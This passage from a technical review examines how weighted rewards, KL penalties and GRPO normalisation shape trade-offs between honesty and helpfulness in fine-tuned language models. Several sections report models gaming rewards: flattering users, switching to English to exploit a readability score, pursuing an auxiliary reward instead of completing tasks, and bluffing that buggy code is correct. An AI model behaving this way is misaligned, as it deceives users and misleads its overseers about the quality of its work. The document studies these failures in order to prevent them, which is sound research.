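To see which mixture, let p be an answer's probability under the new policy and q its probability under the starting model. Move a sliver of probability ε from the blunt answer to the flattering one. The average reward changes by ε times the difference between their rewards. The KL term, which is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all answers, changes by ε times the difference between their values of ln(p/q). At the best policy no such move pays, so the gain in reward must equal the extra penalty:

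R(flattering) − R(blunt) = β · [ln(p/q) for flattering − ln(p/q) for blunt]

The same equation holds for every pair of answers. Solving it for the probabilities gives the formula from the introduction to fine-tuning, now with the weighted sum as its reward:

p ∝ q · exp(R / β)

Suppose the model can give only the two extreme answers, and they are equally likely at the start. At w = 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14 higher. With β = 0.1, its odds are exp(1.4), about 4 to 1, so the model flatters about 80% of the time. With β = 0.02, the odds are exp(7), about 1,100 to 1, and it flatters 99.9% of the time. The table gives the share of flattering answers for other settings.

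| w | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.25 | 59% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 52% | 67% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The results for w above 0.5 mirror those in the table, with bluntness in place of flattery. At β = 1, the answers change gradually with w, but even the extreme values of w leave a third of them unchanged in character. At β = 0.02, nearly all of the change happens between w = 0.45 and w = 0.55. Without a KL penalty, the best policy switches at a single value of w.

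Lu, Herman and Yu prove more generally that if developers add a strongly concave term to the reward (one that curves downward everywhere by at least a fixed amount), each weighting has a single best outcome, which moves continuously with the weights. They used entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability across actions, and a KL penalty has the same curvature. In experiments with simulated walking robots, their method learned faster and varied less between runs than two other methods based on weighted sums. When they tried four strengths of the entropy term on a one-legged hopper, stronger terms made training steadier, but the strongest reduced final performance, which is the same trade-off as between the columns of the table.

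*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) also uses the formula to explain the uneven spacing more exactly, by calculating how fast the result moves along the front as w changes. For a single prompt, the speed is proportional to the variance, under the current policy, of honesty minus helpfulness, divided by β. The result therefore moves fastest when the policy's probability is split most evenly between honest answers and helpful ones. With two answers and β = 0.1, raising w from 0 to 0.1 lowers the share of flattery by about 0.3 percentage points, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the share by 30 points.

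The results so far concern mixtures of the two extreme answers. If the candid answer at (0.5, 0.5) is also available and all three answers start with a probability of one third, training makes the candid answer rarer at every weight. Its share after training is highest at w = 0.5, where it is 23% at β = 0.1 and 4% at β = 0.02. The candid answer keeps a larger share if the starting model already prefers it. For example, if that model gives the candid answer 90% of the time and each extreme 5%, the candid share after training at w = 0.5 is 85% at β = 0.1 and 42% at β = 0.02. A developer who wants an answer in the dent therefore has to put it into the starting model, for example by training on demonstrations of tactful criticism, and then keep the penalty strong enough to stop later training from removing it.

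### When the network is the limit

The convexity results assume that a policy can assign any probability to any answer. But a network computes its probabilities from a fixed set of parameters, so a change that makes it blunter about stories may also make it blunter about wedding speeches. The set of average scores that a given network can reach may therefore not be convex, even though the set for all policies is.

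*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums recover a language model's entire front if the model can represent every distribution over answers and training reaches the maximum for every weighting. These two assumptions rule out this problem, and the paper describes them as easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic. A large model may come close to meeting the first assumption on any one prompt, but the assumption has to hold for all prompts at once, and *Panacea* trains only a small add-on to a frozen model. Whether training reaches the maximum depends on the training process, and no result about the shape of the front can guarantee it.

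Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, studied what happens when a network is too small. They used a linear network, which is simple enough to analyse exactly, with a shared layer and a separate output for each task. Each task is to predict a number from the same input. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, all the tasks reach their lowest possible loss together, so the front shrinks to a single point and every weighting reaches it.

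If the layer is narrower, the tasks compete for it. Hu and colleagues analyzed the two extreme cases, a width of one and a width of one less than the number of tasks. In these cases, the reachable set consists of several curved surfaces (four for three tasks). Where the surfaces cross, they can form a valley, and the bottom of the valley can be a Pareto-optimal point at which all the tasks do moderately well. Whatever the weights, moving up one of the surfaces from that point improves the weighted sum, so no weighting leads to it.

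They then looked for the effect in real data. They used a network with a shared layer of width one to predict the torques of three parts of a robot arm from its position, velocity and acceleration, and fitted it with 100,000 random weightings. The results clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where the network did well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. None of the weightings reached a large region in the middle, but methods that work on the gradients of the separate losses found solutions there.

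Whether weights can reach every good compromise depends partly on the number of tasks, and the experiment has three. For a width of one, Hu and colleagues show that weights reach the whole front if it is possible to reverse the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two of them are negatively correlated. This is always possible with two tasks, because reversing one of them is enough, but it is very unlikely with many. In this model, a weighted sum of two objectives can therefore reach every good compromise. Some compromises can become unreachable when a third objective is added, such as harmlessness, which is often trained alongside honesty and helpfulness.

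The analogy with language models is loose in other ways. Hu and colleagues list the main limits of their analysis: the networks are linear, all the tasks share the same inputs, and intermediate widths remain unsolved. Their tasks also have separate outputs, so a wide network can satisfy all of them, whereas honesty and helpfulness are often scored on the same answer. If no answer to the question about the short story scores (0.9, 0.9), a larger network won't produce one. Extra width is more likely to help with a mixed dataset, in which some prompts call for an honest refusal to guess and others for a full answer, because the network only has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

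As a remedy, Hu and colleagues also suggest training two networks and tossing a coin to decide which one responds. This makes the reachable set convex again, for the same reason as before. A company could easily do this with two versions of an assistant, though each user would still get one version or the other.

### Do weighted sums "provably fail" for language models?

Papers on language models often present the geometric limit as an established defect of weighted sums. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that fixed weights provably fail to capture non-convex fronts and therefore give suboptimal results. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the limitation "well-established", but also reports that several non-linear replacements failed in practice. *One Model for All*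 (2026) more carefully says that weighted sums often miss solutions in non-convex regions.

The statement about non-convex fronts is true, as the candid answer shows, but it doesn't establish that language models have such fronts. Lu, Wang and colleagues argue that they do because a model samples its answers at random, which makes the relation between its parameters and its scores highly non-linear and non-convex. But the supporting line depends only on the set of reachable scores, which can be straight even when that relation is highly non-linear. Take a model with a single parameter θ that gives the blunt answer with probability σ(θ) and the flattering one otherwise, where σ is the logistic function. Its average honesty, 0.2 + 0.7σ(θ), is an S-shaped curve in θ, but its front is still the straight segment from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.2). Random sampling makes the scores along that segment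 reachable, so it counts against a dent in the front.

Jiang and colleagues make the related point that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is generally non-convex when written in terms of the policy, but strongly convex when written in terms of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Lu, Herman and Yu had already disputed the view of irregular reachable sets in the older surveys that Lu, Wang and colleagues cite for their claim.

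The experiments in the 2025 paper can't settle the question either. Lu, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems for accuracy, brevity and clarity, but not honesty. They compared their methods with three fixed weightings, which put 50%, 33% and 25% of the weight on accuracy. Under GRPO, one method did better than the accuracy-heavy weighting on all three objectives. Its accuracy was 85.0% rather than 83.2%, and its average answer was 619 tokens rather than 701. Under equal weights, it improved brevity and clarity but lost a little accuracy. Three weightings are too few to show that no fixed weighting would have done as well. This method also keeps the relative weights the same and multiplies the whole reward by a common factor that changes during training. That factor doesn't change which policy is best, so the improvement must come from better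 training and not from a compromise that the weights had ruled out.

The claim is easier to defend when designers judge each answer on its own and do not count a mixture as a compromise, or when the network, or its trainable part, is too small to combine the behaviours freely. How often the second condition holds in large language models is an open question, and the published fronts offer only partial evidence.

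Zhong and colleagues report convex fronts in problems with up to ten objectives, which agrees with their theorem. But they produced most of those fronts by training on weighted sums. If training succeeds, a weighted sum finds only points that stick out or lie on a straight edge, so its results look convex whether or not the true front has a dent containing better-balanced points. A fairer test would compare weighted sums with a method that can reach points in a dent.

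*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) includes a small comparison of this kind, though not with a language model. It edited neural networks trained on a standard census dataset to make them less biased. One version used weighted sums, and the other used an algorithm that doesn't assume convexity. The two fronts looked similar, but the weighted sums needed many more settings to cover the front, which is the spacing problem that Das and Dennis described.

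Jiang and colleagues measured the spacing between results in a language model trained on two objectives fairly close to helpfulness and honesty. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a KL penalty with a β of 0.05. One reward model scored the quality of the summary and another scored its faithfulness to the facts in the post. Their method, SURF, starts from evenly spaced weights, measures the distances between neighbouring results, shifts the weights towards the wide gaps, and repeats.

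With evenly spaced weights, the widest gap between neighbouring results was 5.9 times the narrowest. With SURF the ratio was 2.9, but this figure was very noisy, with a standard deviation of 5.4. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30. SURF also covered slightly more of the space of good trade-offs for the same amount of training per weighting. With a moderate KL penalty, intermediate weights did lead to intermediate results here, though the results were unevenly spaced.

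Those results are averages over batches of 64 prompts. A model that writes moderately detailed, moderately faithful summaries can have the same average as one that alternates between dry, accurate summaries and lively, careless ones. To tell them apart, a developer would have to check whether the scores of individual summaries cluster in the middle, which would indicate real compromises, or at the two ends, which would indicate a mixture.

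## Why does one objective take over when the weights are equal?

The shape of the front determines which policies score best under a weighted sum, but training has to reach them through many small updates. In GRPO, each update depends on how a few sampled answers compare, and an objective's influence on that comparison can be far larger or smaller than its stated weight. Most experiments on this problem pair accuracy with readability, format or length, and only a few include a reward for honesty.

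### The reward that varies more

GRPO adds up the rewards for each answer and subtracts the group's average. A reward that is the same for every answer therefore drops out, while one that varies a lot has a lot of influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the exact relation for a very large group:

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is the standard deviation of the total, and Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula reduces to σᵢ/σ.

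If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √(1² + 5²), or about 5.10. Their correlations with the advantage are then 1/5.10 = 0.20 and 5/5.10 = 0.98. Both rewards have the same stated weight, but the advantage is almost a copy of the second. Multiplying the first reward's weight by five would give them equal influence.

An honesty score could easily vary less than a helpfulness score. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 and a made-up one scores 0, and the model makes something up in 1% of its answers to a prompt. The honesty score then has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the helpfulness score has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is unrelated to honesty, the correlations with the advantage are 0.31 for honesty and 0.95 for helpfulness. If the model made things up half the time, honesty's correlation would be 0.86, so honesty's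 influence shrinks as the model becomes more honest.

A large variance can also be mostly noise. In a simulation, Ichihara and colleagues had a small network choose among 50 actions, each with a hidden value. Three rewards measured that value with random errors whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1, and the researchers subtracted a tenth of the first reward from the second so that the two conflicted slightly. The best action was largely the same under all three rewards, yet GRPO learned the two more precise ones slowly or not at all.

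The researchers then trained language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They gave equal weight to two rewards, BLEURT for accuracy and jReadability for how easy the Japanese was to read. In the training run whose spread they plotted, the readability reward consistently varied more. The table gives the results for Llama, with GPT-4o-mini judging how often the new translation was better than the original model's.

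| Llama | Accuracy | Readability | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Under GRPO, the model first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It turned one sentence about technology and working from home into a simpler English sentence that left out working from home. The English sentence scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while a Japanese translation from the MO-GRPO model scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. The accuracy score was only 0.12 points lower for the answer in the wrong language, so it did little to prevent the switch to English.

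The same thing happened in Chinese, where the share of Llama's outputs in the wrong language rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. When the researchers added a large penalty for this, the share fell to 1.2% and GRPO's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. The imbalance was so damaging because the model could exploit a flaw in the dominant reward.

### Lost distinctions

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also hide how much better one answer scored than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, so an answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are the same because the gap between the totals and the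 standard deviation GRPO divides by have both doubled.

| Totals of the two answers | GRPO | GRPO without the division | Each reward normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |

(These figures use the sample standard deviation. The version in the bridge example would give −1 and +1 in the GRPO column.)

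Suppose a model is rewarded for honesty and helpfulness, and the worse of two answers earns neither reward. GRPO then reinforces a better answer that is both honest and helpful no more strongly than one that is only helpful. So a prompt where the model can improve only its helpfulness counts as much as one where it can improve both.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to scores that can take any value. If the other answers in the group stay fixed, an answer's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total score, so scores of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) give it the same advantage. This is partly what the designer intended, since equal weights mean that the two answers are equally good.

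Separate normalisation doesn't always distinguish such answers either. Liu, Dong and colleagues give the example of three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and state that their method would produce non-zero advantages. But under their formula, the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites, so they cancel at equal weights.

### A weight that cancels out

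The division has a more serious effect when all the answers tie on one objective. Suppose every sampled answer to a prompt gets the full honesty score of 1. The combined reward is then w + (1 − w) · helpfulness. Subtracting the mean removes the first term, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor (1 − w), which leaves

advantage = (helpfulness − group mean) / group standard deviation of helpfulness

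Training on this prompt is therefore the same at w = 0.1 as at w = 0.9. The size of the differences in helpfulness also cancels, as the size of the gap between the flattering and blunt answers did at w = 0.49.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this problem in reasoning models that earn slightly less reward for each extra token. When every answer to a question is correct, tiny differences in length produce full-sized advantages, and the model learns to shorten its answers instead of solving harder problems. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows that the small weight on an extra reward approximately cancels when all the answers tie on the main reward, but generally does not when the main reward also varies.

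*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model acted as an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. The agent earned 10 points for completing a task, nothing for failing, and up to 0.1 points per attempt for predicting what it would observe next. But in many groups every attempt failed, and there the prediction reward supplied most of the differences in score between attempts. The agent ended up predicting its observations almost perfectly and almost never completing a task.

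Wang repeated the training with prediction weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs the success rate ended at 1% or less, and the advantages were about equally large. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the agent did as well as one trained without the prediction reward.

### The easier objective

Even rewards on the same scale can have different effects if one is easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained three reasoning models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned one point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model was earning nearly all of the length reward within about 100 of the 500 training steps. Correctness dropped meanwhile, which suggests some gradient conflict. Correctness later recovered, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

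The researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length for a model with 7 billion parameters. On AIME, a difficult math exam, length weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

The length objective may have taken over because the model could shorten its answers with little loss of accuracy. GRPO with equal weights cut the share of AIME responses that were too long from 85.6% to 2.1%, while the share that were correct fell from 55.4% to 50.2%. Because the 83.5-point gain on length was much larger than the 5.2-point loss on accuracy, the change raises the combined reward at any length weight above about 0.06.

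A fairer comparison would use a model trained on accuracy alone. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one in a similar experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the accuracy reward alone, the model got 29.6% of AIME 2024 right and kept 40% of its responses within the limit. With both rewards, the figures were 21.0% and 97.1%, so the break-even weight was about 0.15. By either estimate, weights of 0.5 and 0.75 still favour short answers on average. A long attempt may be worth much more on particular problems, which would explain why a weight of 0.25 made a difference.

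Liu, Dong and colleagues got better results by giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. In the table, "always" means the model could receive the length reward even for a wrong answer. MATH problems are easier than AIME problems.

| 7-billion-parameter model | AIME correct | AIME too long | MATH correct | MATH too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
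| GRPO, always | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GRPO, only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, always | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GDPO, only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

A small calculation shows why the condition matters more on hard problems. Let v be the weight on length, and compare a short attempt with a long one that is more likely to be correct. If the length reward is unconditional, the short attempt has the higher expected reward when

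v > P(correct if long) − P(correct if short)

If only correct answers earn it, the short attempt wins when

v > P(correct if long) / P(correct if short) − 1

On a hard problem with chances of 20% and 10%, the condition raises the threshold from 0.1 to 1. On an easy problem with chances of 95% and 94%, the threshold is about 0.01 with or without the condition. With the condition in place, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses, so designers could again use the weight to adjust the balance.

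A developer could similarly award points for helpfulness only to honest answers. In the bridge example, the bluff would then score zero at every w, while the hedge would keep its 0.68 at w = 0.2. But the scorer would also give zero to any honest answer it wrongly marked as dishonest, so this method needs a reliable honesty check.

### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO and GDPO both deal with unequal variances by normalising each reward before adding them:

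advantage = sum of wᵢ · (rewardᵢ − its group mean) / its group standard deviation

In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, each reward's correlation with the advantage becomes 1/√2, or 0.71. The weights now multiply scores with the same spread, so they are closer to effective weights. GDPO then rescales the advantages across the training batch.

In a test of tool use, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, GRPO gave 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct formatting, while GDPO gave 32.8% and 80.7%. When they used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% and no output had the correct format.

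Removing the same division had rescued Wang's agents. The two results are compatible because the division does not cause the imbalance in scale. Ichihara and colleagues show that each reward's correlation with the advantage follows the same formula with or without the division. Removing it keeps a minor reward from taking over when the main reward is tied, but a reward with a range of six points can still dominate one with a range of one.

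Separate normalisation has also helped with goals somewhat closer to honesty. Ye and colleagues used it to train models that describe images, with rewards for correctness, coverage and fluency, and found it worked better than ordinary GRPO. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) used it to train an image generator on faithfulness to the prompt and on human preference. Both scores rose, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other score.

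Other comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. GDPO's average pass rate differed from GRPO's by less than 0.2 percentage points for the three smaller models and was 1.6 points higher for the largest. The GDPO runs of Jiang, Song and colleagues went badly wrong. The table shows average results on five mathematics tests.

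| Training | 4B model: correct | 4B model: within length limit | 8B model: correct | 8B model: within length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 90.4% | 33.3% | 94.3% |
| Rewards summed, then normalised | 39.0% | 96.4% | 46.3% | 98.7% |
| Rewards normalised, then summed | 38.8% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 98.8% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 97.8% | 14.7% | 100.0% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 99.9% | 47.5% | 99.9% |

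GDPO preserved the easy objective and left the models less accurate than before training. But normalising the rewards separately, without GDPO's extra step of rescaling across the batch, did almost no harm, so the drop in accuracy probably came from that step or from how it interacted with the other training settings.

DVAO multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation, which undoes the normalisation. The result is the ordinary weighted sum, minus its mean, divided by a different number. The relative weights are therefore the same as in ordinary GRPO, and only the size of each group's update changes. CorrGRPO also keeps the ordinary sum but changes the divisor so that one reward with a large scale no longer determines the divisor. In an example by Hu, Jing and colleagues, one of three rewards accounted for 91% of the total variance. Both methods beat ordinary GRPO on average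 in their developers' tests, which suggests that the size of the updates can matter as well as the balance between objectives.

### What normalisation erases and amplifies

A designer may have chosen unequal scales on purpose. In the tool-use test, the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, perhaps because correctness mattered more. Normalising each reward separately removes that difference unless the designer restores it through the weights. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable than others.

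Normalisation also removes differences in severity between prompts. If one answer in a group of 16 is a lie and the other 15 are equally honest, the lie gets a normalised honesty score of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26. The scores are the same whether the designer deducts one point for a harmless exaggeration or 100 points for an invented drug dose.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also explains that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable but does harm when they are noisy and close together. With a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the mean squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt. Halving the variance of the reward doubles this bound if everything else stays the same.

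Normalising each reward separately can amplify scoring errors in any objective. If eight answers are equally honest but an imperfect scorer rates them between 0.97 and 0.99, those differences barely affect an ordinary sum when helpfulness scores vary much more widely. Separate normalisation gives the scorer's errors as much influence as real differences in helpfulness.

Rewards that the model has nearly mastered get a similar boost. Several schemes change the weights during training, and the one in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum. On mathematics problems, this method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, though each setting had only one training run.

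This scheme could be risky for honesty. If the average honesty score were 98% of the maximum, the standard version would cut the honesty weight to 2% of its stated value, even if the remaining lies were serious. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has already learned.

The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) describe four failed attempts to use variants of GDPO, the first with five rewards. The diagnosis for two of them was that normalising every reward had diluted the main signal. None of the four did better than an earlier method that gave minor rewards only for correct answers. The evidence is weak because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, but it supports putting a condition on minor rewards, and the same kind of condition worked for Liu, Dong and colleagues.

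A designer can avoid some of these problems by measuring each reward's usual spread once and dividing the reward by that fixed number. A reward that barely varies for one prompt then still barely varies after scaling. Ichihara and colleagues tried this with translation, and neither reward took over. Normalising within each group still worked slightly better, and they warn that the fixed numbers may not suit other kinds of text. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses fixed statistics to put a medical model's correctness, usefulness and format rewards on a common scale, and adds weights that change during training.

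### Tests with an honesty reward

Rare dishonesty is hard to train away partly because most groups contain none. If a model makes something up in 1% of its answers, about 92% of groups of eight contain only honest answers. In those groups, helpfulness determines the advantages at any w below 1, and separate normalisation can't change that. Larger groups would help, and so would prompts that make the model more likely to make things up.

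The closest direct test uses calibration, which is part of honesty in the broad sense. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to split long factual answers into separate claims and give its confidence in each. They first tried a single GRPO reward that added the following for each claim:

z + (1 − (z − p)²) − ε

Here z is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, p is the stated confidence, and ε is a small penalty that discourages padding. The first term rewards accuracy, the second rewards calibration, and the two have equal weights.

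With 16 answers per group, joint training raised accuracy from 78.1% to 83.9%. But the score for how well confidence separated correct claims from wrong ones rose only from 0.605 to 0.620, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 95% of the confidence values were above 0.9.

The formula suggests that one objective takes over because the calibration term mostly rewards accuracy a second time when confidence is high. At a confidence of 0.95, the term is almost 1 for a correct claim and about 0.1 for a wrong one. Lowering the confidence to 0.5 adds 0.65 points if the claim is wrong but subtracts 0.25 if it is correct, so it raises the expected score only when the claim has more than about a 28% chance of being wrong. As the model becomes more accurate, fewer claims meet that condition.

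Competition with accuracy was only one of the causes. When Liu and Wang used GRPO to train calibration alone, the score was 0.602, slightly lower than before. They attribute this to GRPO comparing whole answers that contain different claims, so that differences in reward depend mostly on which claims happen to be true. Direct Preference Optimization on pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence raised the score to 0.648.

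A calibration reward can still have an effect when it is added to other rewards. *SAVOR* (2026) uses GRPO to train a model to answer questions about images, with a summed reward that includes accuracy and calibration. Removing either part of the calibration reward made calibration visibly worse but hardly changed accuracy. Each SAVOR response has one overall confidence value that the reward can compare with one result, unlike Liu and Wang's long answers.

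*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) also uses a weighted sum of rewards for correctness, format and two kinds of calibration. It gives more weight to the reward for faithful confidence, which compares the confidence stated in each sentence with a reference value.

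## What price on "I don't know" stops a model from bluffing?

When a developer can check answers against a key, the weight on honesty sets the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point for helpfulness, a wrong one loses one point for honesty, and "I don't know" scores zero on both. If honesty has weight w and helpfulness has weight 1 − w, a correct answer is worth 1 − w, a wrong one −w, and an abstention 0. Dividing all three by 1 − w doesn't change which choice is best, and gives scores of 1, −c and 0, where c = w/(1 − w) is the penalty for an error.

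### Chow's rule

If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, it earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

p > c / (1 + c)

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states this rule as abstaining when the expected penalty for an error exceeds the penalty for rejecting. With the scores above, the threshold c/(1 + c) equals w, so at a weight of 0.75 on honesty, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

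Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that the small-town bridge opened in 1887. At c = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess scores better on average than "I don't know". At c = 1, the threshold is 50%, and guessing 1887 gains 0.2 points on average. At c = 3, the threshold is 75%, and the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, so "I don't know" is better.

Most tests of language models use c = 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if only correct answers earn credit, abstaining is never the best response, however uncertain the model is. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so these scores can encourage guessing even when they are not part of the training reward.

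OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The table shows what each model would score per 100 questions under different penalties if its answers stayed the same.

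| Penalty c | Threshold | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 | 0 |

A penalty of about 0.04 is enough to put the more cautious model ahead. But at c = 1 and c = 3, a model that never answered would beat both.

### Training with three levels of reward

Telling a trained model about the penalty for errors may have little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with stated penalties of 1 to 100 points per error. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the answers wrong.

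The researchers then used the penalty to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, with a separate run for each value of c. At c = 0, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. At c = 1, errors fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics showed a similar but weaker pattern. Raising c from 0 to 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered correct answers by only about one percentage point. At c = 10, wrong answers fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems and correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the reward for abstention controls the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers.

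*TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a reward for correctness alone gives them all zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. With the −1 penalty, the abstentions score higher than the wrong answers. In training, the abstention rate rose in these groups and fell in groups where answering was the better choice.

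*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a more extreme reward scheme, giving one point for a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty and zero for an error. An answer can never earn more than an abstention, so this is like an infinite c, and the reward alone never favors answering over abstaining. A moderate KL penalty preserved the starting model's accuracy. The trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 55.2% of general-knowledge questions and 27.5% of difficult science questions, mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong.

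Despite these successes, a given penalty may not work. *KARL* (2026) reports that the same 1, 0, −1 reward made a model abstain too much early in training. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", the rewards no longer vary and learning stops. In the puzzle experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, the c = 20 model ended up abstaining on everything.

### When bluffing is the safe choice

Chow's rule assumes that the reward for an answer is uncertain and the reward for "I don't know" is fixed. In some tasks, though, a bluff is certain to be rewarded. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies both situations. In its code task, a model says whether a Python function is correct. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Tests can't prove that a function is correct, so the answer "correct" is rewarded without a check.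 Calling a buggy function "correct" is therefore a bluff that always earns a reward.

| Task | Sure payoff b | Payoff r if the check succeeds | Result of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Says a statement follows from the given rules, without a valid proof | Says it doesn't follow, and lists everything that does | The model claims that everything follows |
| Code | Says "correct" | Says "buggy", with an input that causes a failure | The model calls buggy functions correct |
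| Mathematics | Says "I don't know" | Gives the right answer | The model always abstains |

Let p be the share of attempts that pass the check before training. The average reward for an attempt is pr, so attempting an answer beats the sure payoff b for saying "I don't know" when pr > b.

This comparison ignores the functions that really are correct. Training on them makes the verdict "correct" more likely, and the effect carries over to buggy functions. To include it, let h be the probability that the model calls a particular function buggy. The researchers used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. In that version, a group of answers pushes the verdict towards "buggy" in proportion to h(1 − h) times the payoff gap between "buggy" and "correct". The factor h(1 − h) is close to zero when nearly all the answers agree. The gap is pr − b on a buggy function and −d on a correct one,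 where d is how much more the right verdict pays there. Adding the pushes from all the functions gives a total effect on the buggy ones proportional to

W_t(p̃r − b) − s · W_o · d

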